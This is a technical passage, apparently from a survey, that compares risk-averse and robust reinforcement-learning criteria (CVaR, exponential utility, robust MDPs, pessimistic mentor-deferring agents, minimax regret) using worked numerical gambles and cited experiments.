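One gamble is enough to compare the main criteria exactly. Its payoff is −100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is either one in a million or one in a hundred. The average payoff is −0.0001 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the worst case is −100 in both, the same tie as in the A/B example on a smaller scale. Most of the criteria below have a parameter that moves them from the average towards the worst case, and they give the two cases different values until that parameter is very close to its worst-case limit.

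### Averaging the worst few percent

CVaR at level α, short for conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Take α = 0.05. If a catastrophe happens in 1% of runs, catastrophes make up a fifth of the worst 5%. The other four fifths pay 0, so the average is −20. In general, the gamble scores

CVaR = −100 · min(1, p/α)

which is −0.002 when p is one in a million. CVaR multiplies both small probabilities by the same factor, 1/α = 20, so the second gamble still scores 10,000 times worse than the first, just as it does on average.

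Two gambles tie only when both probabilities of catastrophe are at least α. At α = 0.05, hazards of 0.05 and 0.5 both score −100, because the worst 5% of runs are all catastrophes. A designer who lowers α to make the agent more cautious therefore also makes smaller hazards tie with large ones. At α = 0.001 our two gambles score −0.1 and −100, but at α = 0.000001 both score −100.

As α approaches zero, CVaR becomes the worst-case value for every positive p. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls this limit arguably the most risk-averse measure, since it depends only on a distribution's worst outcome. Some papers number the levels in reverse. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), level 1 is the worst case and level 0 is the average, so 0.95 there corresponds to α = 0.05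 here.

Value-at-risk, which uses the return at a single percentile, has the opposite problem. At the 5% level both gambles score 0 because both catastrophes are rarer than 5%, and they would still score 0 if the catastrophic payoff were minus a million. Heger himself proposed a criterion of this kind, the α-value criterion, which Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) describe in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* as an extension of worst-case control that ignores bad outcomes with a probability below α.

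### Exponential utility

Exponential utility gives large losses extra weight by averaging e^(−θX) instead of the payoff X, then takes a logarithm to get back to the units of reward. The parameter θ is the agent's risk aversion. For the gamble, the score is

−(1/θ) · ln(1 − p + p·e^(100θ))

For small θ this is roughly the average minus θ/2 times the variance. The next table shows what happens as θ grows.

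| θ | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0002 | −1.70 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −53.99 | 53.8 |
| 1 | −86.18 | −95.39 | 9.21 |
| 10 | −98.62 | −99.54 | 0.92 |

The gap widens at first and then closes. Once θ is large, the term p·e^(100θ) swamps the rest, and the score is close to −100 + (1/θ)·ln(1/p). Subtracting one gamble's score from the other's leaves a gap of

(1/θ) · ln(p₂/p₁) = ln(10,000)/θ ≈ 9.2/θ

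The gap is positive at every finite θ, but at θ = 100 it is only 0.09, and the error in an approximate value function could easily hide a difference that small. Coraluppi and Marcus prove that the limit as θ grows is the minimax criterion for any task with a finite number of steps.

The right θ also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the payoff is −200 instead of −100 and θ stays at 0.1, the scores become −61.9 and −153.9. Doubling the loss makes the one-in-a-million gamble's score about 280 times worse, whereas its CVaR would only double. A designer who sets θ without knowing the size of the worst loss could get an agent that gives rare disasters almost no weight or one that behaves much like Heger's.

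### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Mihatsch and Neuneier considered the worst-case criterion too restrictive because it serves only agents that avoid risk at any price, while many applications need to balance risk against average performance. They wanted an adjustable criterion that an agent could learn without a model. Their rule leaves the rewards alone and changes how Q-learning responds to surprises. A surprise δ is the difference between the new target and the old entry. Writing η for the learning rate, since α is now the CVaR level, the update is

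Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 − κ)δ if δ > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 + κ)δ if δ ≤ 0

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at κ = 0.9 a bad surprise counts 19 times as much as a good one of the same size.

The entry settles where the weighted surprises cancel out on average. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* by Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), which shares its title with Mihatsch and Neuneier's paper, gives the general equation. Let m be the value of the gamble. A catastrophe is then a surprise of −100 − m, and a payoff of 0 is a pleasant surprise of −m, so

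(1 − p)(1 − κ)(−m) + p(1 + κ)(−100 − m) = 0

Solving for m gives

m = −100 · p(1 + κ) / [ p(1 + κ) + (1 − p)(1 − κ) ]

At κ = 0.9, the gambles score about −0.002 and −16.1. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of catastrophe by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which is 19 here, and taking an ordinary average. For rare events this is nearly the same as CVaR at α = 0.05, which multiplies the probability by 20. Unlike CVaR, the formula also distinguishes between common hazards. Catastrophe probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 score −50 and −95, while CVaR gives −100 for both.

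As κ approaches 1, the term (1 − p)(1 − κ) vanishes and m approaches −100 for every positive p. The rarer the catastrophe, the closer κ must be to 1 before m gets near −100. At κ = 0.99, the one-in-a-million gamble scores −0.02 and the other scores −66.8. The one-in-a-million gamble scores as low as −50 only when κ is within about two millionths of 1. At κ = 1, which the rule excludes, good surprises would have no effect. With η = 1/2, a bad surprise would then replace the entry with the target, and the update would be exactly Heger's.

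The gamble supports Mihatsch and Neuneier's complaint. An agent with κ = 0.9 is already very cautious, since it would need a payment of about 16 to accept a 1% chance of losing 100, an average loss of only 1. Yet it would accept the one-in-a-million chance of the same loss for about 0.002. Under the worst-case criterion, it would need 100 to accept either risk.

*Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019), which uses the rule to train a trading agent, notes that the rule converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. In practice, κ is hard to interpret. Geibel and Wysotzki object that there is no explicit formula for its influence on the values. The two-outcome gamble does have one, because we know in advance which outcome will be the bad surprise. With many outcomes, which ones are bad surprises depends on m, the number we are trying to find.

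### Limits on the worst case and on its probability

Coraluppi and Marcus combined the average and the worst case in another way. In terms of rewards, their mixed objective maximises the average return among policies whose worst-case return is at or above a chosen floor. If the floor is as high as any policy can guarantee, the result is the minimax policy with the best average. If the floor is low enough, it has no effect, and the result is the ordinary optimal policy. They prove that the policies this produces are exactly the efficient ones, which no other policy dominates.

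A floor above −100 rules out both gambles, A and B. A floor of −100 or lower allows both, and the agent then breaks the tie in favour of A, which has the better average. But once all the policies satisfy the floor, the agent is no more cautious than an ordinary Q-learner. Given the earlier choice between the careful action and the reckless one, which had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, it picks the reckless one for an extra 2.5 on average, as Malfaz and Salichs's agent does.

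In the earlier three-action example from Coraluppi and Marcus, the actions have exponential costs of 1.050, 1.011 and 1.020 at θ = 0.1, so exponential utility picks action 2. The mixed objective picks action 1 if the cap on total cost is at least 2, and action 3 if the cap is lower. Action 2 makes the worst later cost much less likely than action 1 does, but the mixed objective never picks it, because neither of the objective's two measures shows how likely the worst total is.

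The mixed objective also requires the agent to remember how much reward it has earned so far. Suppose the floor on total reward is −15 and the agent faces the earlier choice between "short", which can lose it 20, and "long", which always yields 4. An agent that has already earned 5 can choose "short" and stay at or above the floor, but one that has earned nothing could fall to −20, although both are in the same state. Coraluppi and Marcus solve the problem by dynamic programming with known transition probabilities, and the solution is more complex than for exponential utility.

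A designer could instead limit the probability of disaster, as Geibel and Wysotzki do. They define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state and maximise average return subject to a risk of at most ω. With ω = 0.001, the agent may take the first gamble but not the second, and with ω = 0.01 it rejects the reckless action. In a grid world where they applied this method, all policies had the same worst-case outcome, so the worst-case criterion could not distinguish between them. Variance didn't help either, because a policy that headed for the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

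This risk is easy to learn because it is an expected return. If the agent gets a penalty of 1 for reaching an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected total penalty is the probability of reaching an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which they call a heuristic, weights value against risk and raises the weight on value until the risk reaches the limit.

The approach works best in tasks that end. The A/B example ends only in catastrophe, so the probability of eventually meeting one is 1 under both policies. The policies tie again, and breaking the tie would require a time limit or discounting.

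### When the gamble is repeated

In a task with many steps, the agent can apply a risk measure once to the whole return or at every step. The per-step version, which Shen and colleagues write as a nested formula, replaces the average in the value equation with the risk measure. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule also works per step, because it reweights the temporal-difference error at each one.

CVaR at α = 0.05, applied at each step, counts a hazard of 0.01 as 0.2. The chance of surviving 20 such steps is 82%, but the agent values its future as if the chance were about 1%. The table below gives the values of the earlier policies A and B, whose hazards are one in a million and one in a hundred.

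| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100.0 | −0.09 |
| Mihatsch and Neuneier, κ = 0.9 | 99.96 | −62.3 |
| CVaR per step, α = 0.05 | 99.96 | −68.6 |
| Worst case | −100 | −100 |

Both per-step criteria penalise B heavily and still rank A far above it. They become much less reliable when a disaster requires several pieces of bad luck in a row. Suppose a robot is lost only if three safeguards fail on successive steps, each with probability 0.01, and losing it has a payoff of −100. The real probability of losing it is one in a million, so the CVaR of the whole return is −0.002. Per-step CVaR multiplies each of the three probabilities by 20, so the chance of loss becomes 0.2³ = 0.008 and the score is −0.8, which is 400 times worse. Each further safeguard would multiply the exaggeration by another 20.

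If ordinary failures have a probability of at least α, per-step CVaR equals the worst-case value. For example, each move of the robot that has to reach a charging point fails with probability 0.1. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes on every step are all failures, so the robot values each route as if it would never arrive.

| Behaviour | CVaR per step | CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|---|
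| Route of 3 moves | −10 | −4.21 |
| Route of 20 moves | −10 | −9.35 |
| Driving in circles forever | −10 | −10 |

Both columns use α = 0.05. The whole-return version applies the factor of 20 (1/α) only once, to the worst 5% of complete journeys. Even a bad journey on the short route has only a few failed moves.

Whole-return CVaR is sometimes the harsher of the two, however. If an agent faces a hazard of 0.01 on each of six steps and receives no other reward, its total chance of catastrophe is 5.9%. That is above α, so whole-return CVaR is −100, while per-step CVaR is −73.8. Whole-return CVaR would also be −100 for any larger hazard. A designer who uses it therefore has to choose α with the length of the task in mind, because hazards well below α on one step can add up to more than α over the task.

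Whole-return CVaR is also harder to optimise. One way to compute it is

CVaR(R) = max over ξ of [ ξ − (1/α) · E max(ξ − R, 0) ]

where ξ is a target return and the last term is a penalty for falling short of it. For the gamble with p = 0.01, the best target is 0 and the average shortfall is 1. Multiplying by 20 gives −20, as before. In a long task, whether the next loss causes a shortfall depends on how much the agent has already earned, so the best action can depend on its history as well as its state. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that dynamic programming works for this objective only if the state includes an extra continuous variable, which makes the policy harder both to compute and to use. Per-step CVaR avoids the extra variable, but Su calls it an inaccurate approximation that is difficult to interpret.

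The per-step measures are closely linked to uncertainty sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, equals the lowest average over some set of probability distributions. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* points out that per-step measures remove the need to write those sets down.

Without discounting, exponential utility gives the same value whether it is applied step by step or to the whole return, because e^(−θ(X+Y)) is the product of e^(−θX) and e^(−θY). This makes it convenient for dynamic programming. Discounting removes this equivalence because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, which reduces the agent's effective risk aversion towards it to θγᵏ. With γ = 0.9, effective risk aversion falls to 1% of θ after 44 steps. Coraluppi and Marcus note that the best policy then generally depends on the number of steps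 taken so far.

### What risk-averse Q-learning can now compute

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Q-learning algorithm for exponential utility in tasks without discounting. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) − η · (e^(−θδ) − 1)

where δ is the surprise, as before. A good surprise can raise an entry by at most η, while the effect of a bad one grows exponentially with its size. If θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and the entry is near 0, a single payoff of −100 lowers it by about 22. Large jumps like this are a problem for neural networks. Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, write that methods which adjust a policy directly to improve exponential utility need high-variance, numerically unstable updates, and that this had restricted earlier model-free work to simple tasks and tables.

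Su and colleagues prove that their table converges under the usual learning-rate conditions if every surprise stays within preset bounds. If one falls outside them, the algorithm returns a value of minus infinity. It needs this check because the true value can be infinite without discounting. In the charging-point task, with no discounting and a penalty of 1 per move, the 3-move and 20-move routes score −3.6 and −24.2 at θ = 1. Once θ reaches ln 10 (about 2.3), the weight on long runs of failures grows as fast as their probability shrinks, so every route scores minus infinity and the agent can't choose between them.

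Their second algorithm uses the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which, like CVaR, has a level α. It runs the first algorithm on the same data for each θ in a list, subtracts ln(1/α)/θ from each score and keeps the policy with the highest result. EVaR is always finite in the tasks they consider, and at least one optimal policy for it depends only on the current state.

Su and colleagues describe EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR, but the two differ widely for very rare disasters. At α = 0.05, our gambles have EVaR scores of −25.8 and −76.8, compared with CVaR scores of −0.002 and −20. EVaR still distinguishes the hazards, and like CVaR it reaches −100 only when p reaches α. But it scores a one-in-a-million catastrophe as if its probability were about one in four, which few designers would expect from a level of 5%.

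The test of the EVaR algorithm used a cliff world where the agent moved in its chosen direction 91% of the time and in each of the other three directions 3% of the time. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, while falling brought a penalty between 0.5 and 0.9 and sent the agent back to a fixed square. At α = 0.2, the difference between the learned value and an exact solution shrank to about zero after about 20,000 samples. Six runs with different random seeds gave similar values.

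A comparison of two learned policies over 48,000 simulated episodes is harder to accept. The policy for α = 0.2 had an average return of 1.92, and all its returns were above 0. The policy for α = 0.6, which was supposed to be less risk-averse, averaged −0.074. EVaR can't exceed the average, so the second policy's EVaR at α = 0.6 is negative. The first policy's EVaR would be positive at that level, so the second policy was probably not optimal for α = 0.6. Su and colleagues report the check against exact values only for α = 0.2.

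Other recent work studies how much data an agent needs or extends risk-averse learning beyond tables of values. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) derives sample requirements for exponential utility applied per step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) extends per-step risk-averse Q-learning to values that are linear in a set of features. The agent estimates the risk of each transition from small batches of N samples, and the upper bound on its total loss during learning contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps in an episode. Even with the smallest batch, N = 2, the factor is 512 for 10 steps and 524,288 for 20. The bound may be much too pessimistic, so it gives little information about long tasks, and one of the paper's two test problems is a bandit task with a short horizon.

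Research on CVaR also continues, for example in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026). With a limited training budget, an agent may never see a rare catastrophe. In 20,000 tries of the one-in-a-million gamble, it has about a 2% chance of seeing even one. If it sees none, its estimate is 0 whichever of these measures it uses.

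## Does it help to assume the worst about the model instead of the outcome?

Unlike a risk measure that relies only on the agent's experience, a robust MDP can account for a catastrophe the agent has never seen, provided the designer's uncertainty set includes models in which it occurs. A policy's score is its lowest average return under any model in the set, so the agent is pessimistic about how likely a catastrophe is but doesn't have to assume that one will happen.

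### From the worst outcome to the worst model

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robust MDP as a game between a controller, who picks a policy, and an adversary, who picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. Among the early results they cite are those of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005, which show when the agent can solve this game one step at a time. If P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over next states, the equation is

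V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ) ]

This is the ordinary equation for expected values if every set contains a single distribution, and Heger's equation if every set contains all distributions on the action's support. In the second case, the minimum over distributions equals the minimum over possible next states, because an average can't be lower than its lowest term and the adversary can make it equal to that term by giving the worst next state a probability of 1. Q̂-learning therefore solves the robust MDP with the largest uncertainty set that adds no new outcomes.

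The one-step equation assumes that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This can make the agent more pessimistic than the designer intended. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges, and a storm has weakened exactly one of them. The weakened bridge collapses with probability 0.1, which gives a reward of −100, and the other is safe. Whichever bridge is weak, the expected return is −10. A rectangular set lets the adversary weaken both, so the chance of a collapse becomes 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the value falls to −19.

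Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, note that without rectangularity the problem requires more computation to solve and can be provably intractable. Wang and colleagues examined 36 combinations of controller and adversary and found that the one-step equation holds whenever the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. It can fail when the adversary has less freedom, for example when it must keep the same transition probabilities throughout. An agent with a memory may then learn which model it faces and do better than the equation predicts.

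### Policies A and B with an adversary

Heger's criterion can't separate policy A (a reward of 10 a step, with a hazard of one in a million) from policy B (1 a step, one in a hundred). Suppose now that on each step the adversary can move up to δ = 0.05 of probability from survival to catastrophe. The hazards become 0.050001 and 0.06, and the earlier formula gives

A: (0.949999 × 10 − 0.050001 × 100) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.949999) ≈ 31.0

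B: (0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 100) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.94) ≈ −32.9

The agent is much more pessimistic than the true hazards justify, but it still ranks A far above B. The next table shows what happens as the adversary gets stronger.

| δ | Value of A | Value of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | −0.1 | 100.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.7 | −8.6 | 90.3 |
| 0.05 | 31.0 | −32.9 | 63.9 |
| 0.2 | −42.9 | −69.9 | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | −81.8 | −90.4 | 8.5 |
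| 0.9 | −97.8 | −98.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives for so long. If q is the lowest chance of surviving a step that the adversary can impose, a policy with reward r has the value

V = −100 + q(r + 10) / (1 − 0.9q)

This is above −100 whenever q is above zero. A has both the higher reward and the higher q, so it scores higher until the adversary can make its catastrophe certain. The set then includes the worst outcome with probability 1 for both policies, so they tie, as they do under Heger's criterion.

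The robust agent is also less conservative than Heger's agent when a safe action is available. Suppose both agents can "stay" for a reward of 0, and the adversary can't add a hazard to this action. Heger's agent stays forever. The robust agent prefers A when A's value is positive, which is true for any δ below about 0.09.

Harmless experience can make a robust agent less cautious, whereas it never raises an entry in Heger's table. For example, the designer could set δ to 3/n, the earlier rough limit on a hazard's probability after n harmless tries. After 60 harmless tries, δ would be 0.05 and A would be worth 31.0. After 3,000, δ would be 0.001 and A would be worth 98.0.

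### The shape of the uncertainty set

Moving a fixed amount of probability to catastrophe removes most of the relative difference between small hazards. At δ = 0.05, B's hazard is only 1.2 times A's instead of ten thousand times, and most of A's remaining lead comes from its higher reward. The effect is clearer in the earlier single choice between a careful action, which has a reward of 10 and a hazard of one in a million, and a reckless one, which has a reward of 25 and a hazard of 0.1. The table compares an adversary that can add 0.05 to any hazard with one that can multiply any hazard by 1.5.

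| Action | No adversary | Adds 0.05 | Multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Reckless | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Both adversaries raise the reckless action's hazard to 0.15, but only the one that multiplies the hazard leads the agent to choose the careful action. The adversary that adds 0.05 treats the designer's estimate of one in a million as doubtful, which makes sense if the estimate comes from 60 tries but makes little sense if it comes from millions.

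Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that the usual robust objective is averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral towards chance within each model. He considers this natural when an agent will run the same policy many times, so good and bad luck average out. The objective doesn't address Heger's concern about someone who gets only one run. If a designer knows the reckless action's hazard is exactly 0.1, the uncertainty set contains only one model, and the robust agent takes the gamble.

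The set also determines whether the agent considers outcomes it has never seen. One common design includes every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a reference distribution. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and no distribution in these sets gives any probability to outcomes that the reference rules out. Another design uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Neufeld and Sester point out that a Wasserstein set can include distributions with new outcomes, which matters if the reference comes from past observations and new outcomes may occur in the future. They recommend KL sets for designers who are confident that they know which outcomes are possible.

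Suppose an agent has observed 3,000 safe steps. A KL set around the observed frequencies gives catastrophe a probability of zero, however large the set. A Wasserstein set with radius 0.5 around the same frequencies lets the adversary move 0.05 of probability to a catastrophe state 10 units away. If the designer had placed that state 100 units away, the adversary could move only 0.005, so the agent's caution depends on how the states are numbered. A large enough Wasserstein set contains every distribution over every state, including impossible transitions, and can therefore be more pessimistic than Heger's criterion.

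### Learning robust values from samples

*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* presents an algorithm for a finite list of candidate models, each with a simulator. On each step, the agent uses past samples to estimate the average target under every candidate. It then samples the next state from the simulator of the candidate with the lowest average and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. It also samples each of the other simulators once to improve its estimates of their transition probabilities.

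The minimum here determines only which model supplies the next state. The learning rate still averages the targets, so the agent recovers from bad starting values and unusual targets as ordinary Q-learning does. The table converges to the robust values with probability 1 under the usual conditions. If the designer already knows the candidates' probabilities, the agent can use them directly and allow for a one-in-a-million hazard without waiting for a simulator to produce one.

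The paper also bounds the error after a finite number of steps. With a learning rate of 1/(t + 1), the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits to the least-visited state-action pair. For a small coin game with 11 states, 3 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two candidate models, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence after about 27 million visits to every pair. In the paper's tests, which used a different learning rate, the error was small after about 100,000 steps in total. The bound therefore doesn't help much in deciding how long to train.

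Neufeld and Sester handle Wasserstein sets, which contain infinitely many distributions. They use a mathematical duality to replace the search over distributions with a search over one number, λ ≥ 0. In the simplest version, for a set of radius ε, the target after reaching s′ is

min over y of [ r(s, a, y) + γ · max over b of Q(y, b) + λ · d(s′, y) ] − λε

where d(s′, y) is the distance between the two states. The adversary may replace the observed state s′ with a worse state y, but pays λ for each unit of distance. The agent sets λ to the value that gives the highest average target under the reference distribution. If λ is 0, distance costs nothing and the target is the worst one anywhere in the state space. Otherwise, a bad state counts only if it is close enough to the states that the agent is likely to reach. Neufeld and Sester prove convergence with probability 1 under similar conditions.

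They also bound how much value the agent can lose through its caution, provided the true model is in the set and transitions don't change too sharply between states and actions. The bound is proportional to ε, so it vanishes as the set shrinks, but it can be loose. In their version of the coin game, with a discount factor of 0.45, it exceeds the highest possible return once ε is above about 0.17.

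### How strong should the adversary be?

In the coin game, the agent sees how many of ten coins show heads and can bet that the next throw will have more heads, bet that it will have fewer, or decline to bet. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong or the number stays the same. In the reference model, the coins are fair. A Wasserstein set of radius ε includes every binomial model whose chance of heads is within ε/10 of one half, along with many other distributions.

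Neufeld and Sester trained an ordinary agent and three robust ones, then let each play 100,000 rounds with coins of various biases. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* repeated the game with a set of just two models, one with a 0.5 chance of heads and the other with a 0.6 chance. The table gives total profits.

| True chance of heads | Ordinary | Two models | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
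| 0.5 | 35,082 | 30,484 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 22,956 | 29,857 | 13,170 | 4,373 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −656 | 13,212 | 16,825 | 11,139 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −18,374 | −10,339 | 4,451 | 15,276 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −31,091 | −29,843 | −24,427 | −7,611 | 0 |

The agent with two models does best when the chance of heads is 0.6, which its set includes, and earns only about 13% less than the ordinary agent when the coins are fair. It does badly at 0.8 and 0.9, which are outside its set. The agent with ε = 2 never bets. Heger's agent would also never bet, since every bet can lose.

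For ε = 2, *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* reports a policy that still bets after 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 heads, but Neufeld and Sester found that the best policy is never to bet. A hand calculation shows that Neufeld and Sester are right. After a throw with no heads, the best bet is that the next throw will have more, which loses only if there are again none. With a radius of 2, the adversary can raise the chance of no heads from about 0.1% to 52%, so even this bet loses on average. By symmetry, the same is true after ten heads, and every other bet is worse. The later paper therefore probably understates how much profit is lost by using large Wasserstein sets, which would strengthen its case for a short list of models.

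In a test with stock data, the robust agent avoided a loss in all three test periods but missed most of the gains when prices rose. Agents received 1 for correctly predicting the direction of a day's return and −1 for a wrong prediction, minus a small penalty for changing position. The four candidate models came from a volatile period, a rising one, a falling one and the whole training history. In a test period where most stocks' returns were negative, the robust agent averaged 0.0005 per trade, while the ordinary agent trained on all the data averaged −0.0397. In two later periods, when prices mostly rose, the robust agent averaged 0.0168 and 0.0069, compared with 0.0469 and 0.0559 for the ordinary agent.

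Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. A weak adversary may leave the agent unprepared for changes it will meet in deployment, while a strong one makes it prepare for unrealistic cases and behave too cautiously. They give no formula for the right strength. Small allowances also compound. With δ = 0.05, the agent acts as if A had a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 steps, when the true chance is 99.99%.

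Cohen and Hutter raise a more basic objection to robust MDPs as a defence against unknown dangers. These methods usually assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities approximately everywhere. To learn them, it would have to explore everywhere, including the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### An agent that builds the set from its beliefs

Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent starts by giving some prior probability to every world model it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It forms its uncertainty set by adding models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. If three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two when β = 0.95 and all three when β = 0.98.

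Once a model is in the set, its probability no longer matters. If the model with probability 0.03 predicts disaster, it can determine the whole score if it is in the set and has no influence otherwise. Heger's method treats individual outcomes similarly.

The agent defers to its mentor when its own best score is zero, and it also makes a random check on each step. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own pessimistic score by more than a random margin, the agent defers. Without this rule, a pessimistic agent might never find out that the mentor knows a better strategy.

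Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers:

- In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.
- If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before.

The last result covers any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, even if the designers never thought of it. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the uncertainty set and any action that would cause the event scores zero, so the agent must choose something else or defer.

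The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the model used in the proof. If that prior is one in 100,000, keeping this bound at 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with much more confidence in the true model.

The guarantee applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so the agent also avoids beneficial actions that have no precedent, unless the mentor takes them first. It covers the agent's choices, not their random outcomes. If A has already been used safely, taking it again isn't a new event, so the guarantee doesn't remove its one-in-a-million hazard.

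The agent doesn't merely copy its mentor, though. In one example the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

These guarantees require an enormous amount of computation. The agent has to update its beliefs over what may be infinitely many models, and the planning algorithm scores every possible history up to a fixed horizon. With γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8⁴⁴ histories, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Cohen and Hutter say the method is tractable only for very simple classes of models. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent needs its mentor.

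### Learning when to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) built a practical agent that is pessimistic about rewards and assumes the transitions are known. They train many neural networks to predict rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs but often differ on unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly samples N networks and improves its policy against the average of the k networks that predict the lowest rewards for its current policy. Setting k = N gives the ordinary average, and a small k/N gives something close to CVaR over the models.

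In the main experiment, the agent saw 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for naming the digit and 0 for a wrong answer, or it could ask for help and earn 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, without further rewards. Suppose 19 of 20 sampled networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a shoe a 7, and one predicts 0. The average is 0.95, so an ordinary agent answers "7". A 1-of-20 agent scores that answer at 0 and asks for help.

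| Images | How the agent chose its policy | Help requests by the 1-of-20 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | for all images together | 29% |
| Clothing | for each image separately | 89% |
| Letters | for each image separately | 68% |

When the agent chose a policy for each image separately, it asked for help 46 times as often as an ordinary agent on clothing and 69 times as often on letters. Many of the letters it tried to answer looked like digits, such as o and s. It stayed accurate on familiar digits and asked for help on less than 2% of them. The gap between 29% and 89% also depends on how freely the adversary can choose. With separate choices, it can pick the worst network for each image, but with a joint policy it has to pick one that is bad across all of them.

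The agent had to learn from data that asking for help was safe. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, reducing k didn't make the agent more cautious, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help reliably gave a reward of 0.25. With 10% of the data, the more pessimistic agents did ask for help more often.

Another experiment tested caution over many steps. A simulated car received a reward of 1 for each move forward and saw obstacles only beside the road during training. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary agent still drove at almost full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it.

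The method still takes account of how widely the networks agree. If one network in a thousand predicts a disaster, only about 2% of samples of 20 will include it. The method's main limits are that it needs a table of states, exact evaluation of each policy and known transitions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that uncertain transitions would probably require policies that depend on the whole history. The method would therefore not apply directly to an agent that is unsure of A's hazard.

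### Comparing each policy with the best one available

A robust agent can still face a tie if its set includes a model in which every policy ends in catastrophe. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one in the same model. The regret of policy π in model p is

regret(π, p) = [best expected value in p] − [expected value of π in p]

The agent finds each policy's largest regret over the set of models and picks the one with the smallest maximum. If every policy scores −100 in some model, they all have zero regret there, so that model can't affect the choice.

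The criterion also puts less weight on small differences in bad models. Suppose a robot has two routes across a warehouse floor that may be dry or icy.

| Route | Value if dry | Value if icy | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | −9 | −9 | 90 |

A robust agent takes the slow route to gain 1 on ice, although it gives up 90 on a dry floor. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret takes the fast route, because that gives up at most 1.

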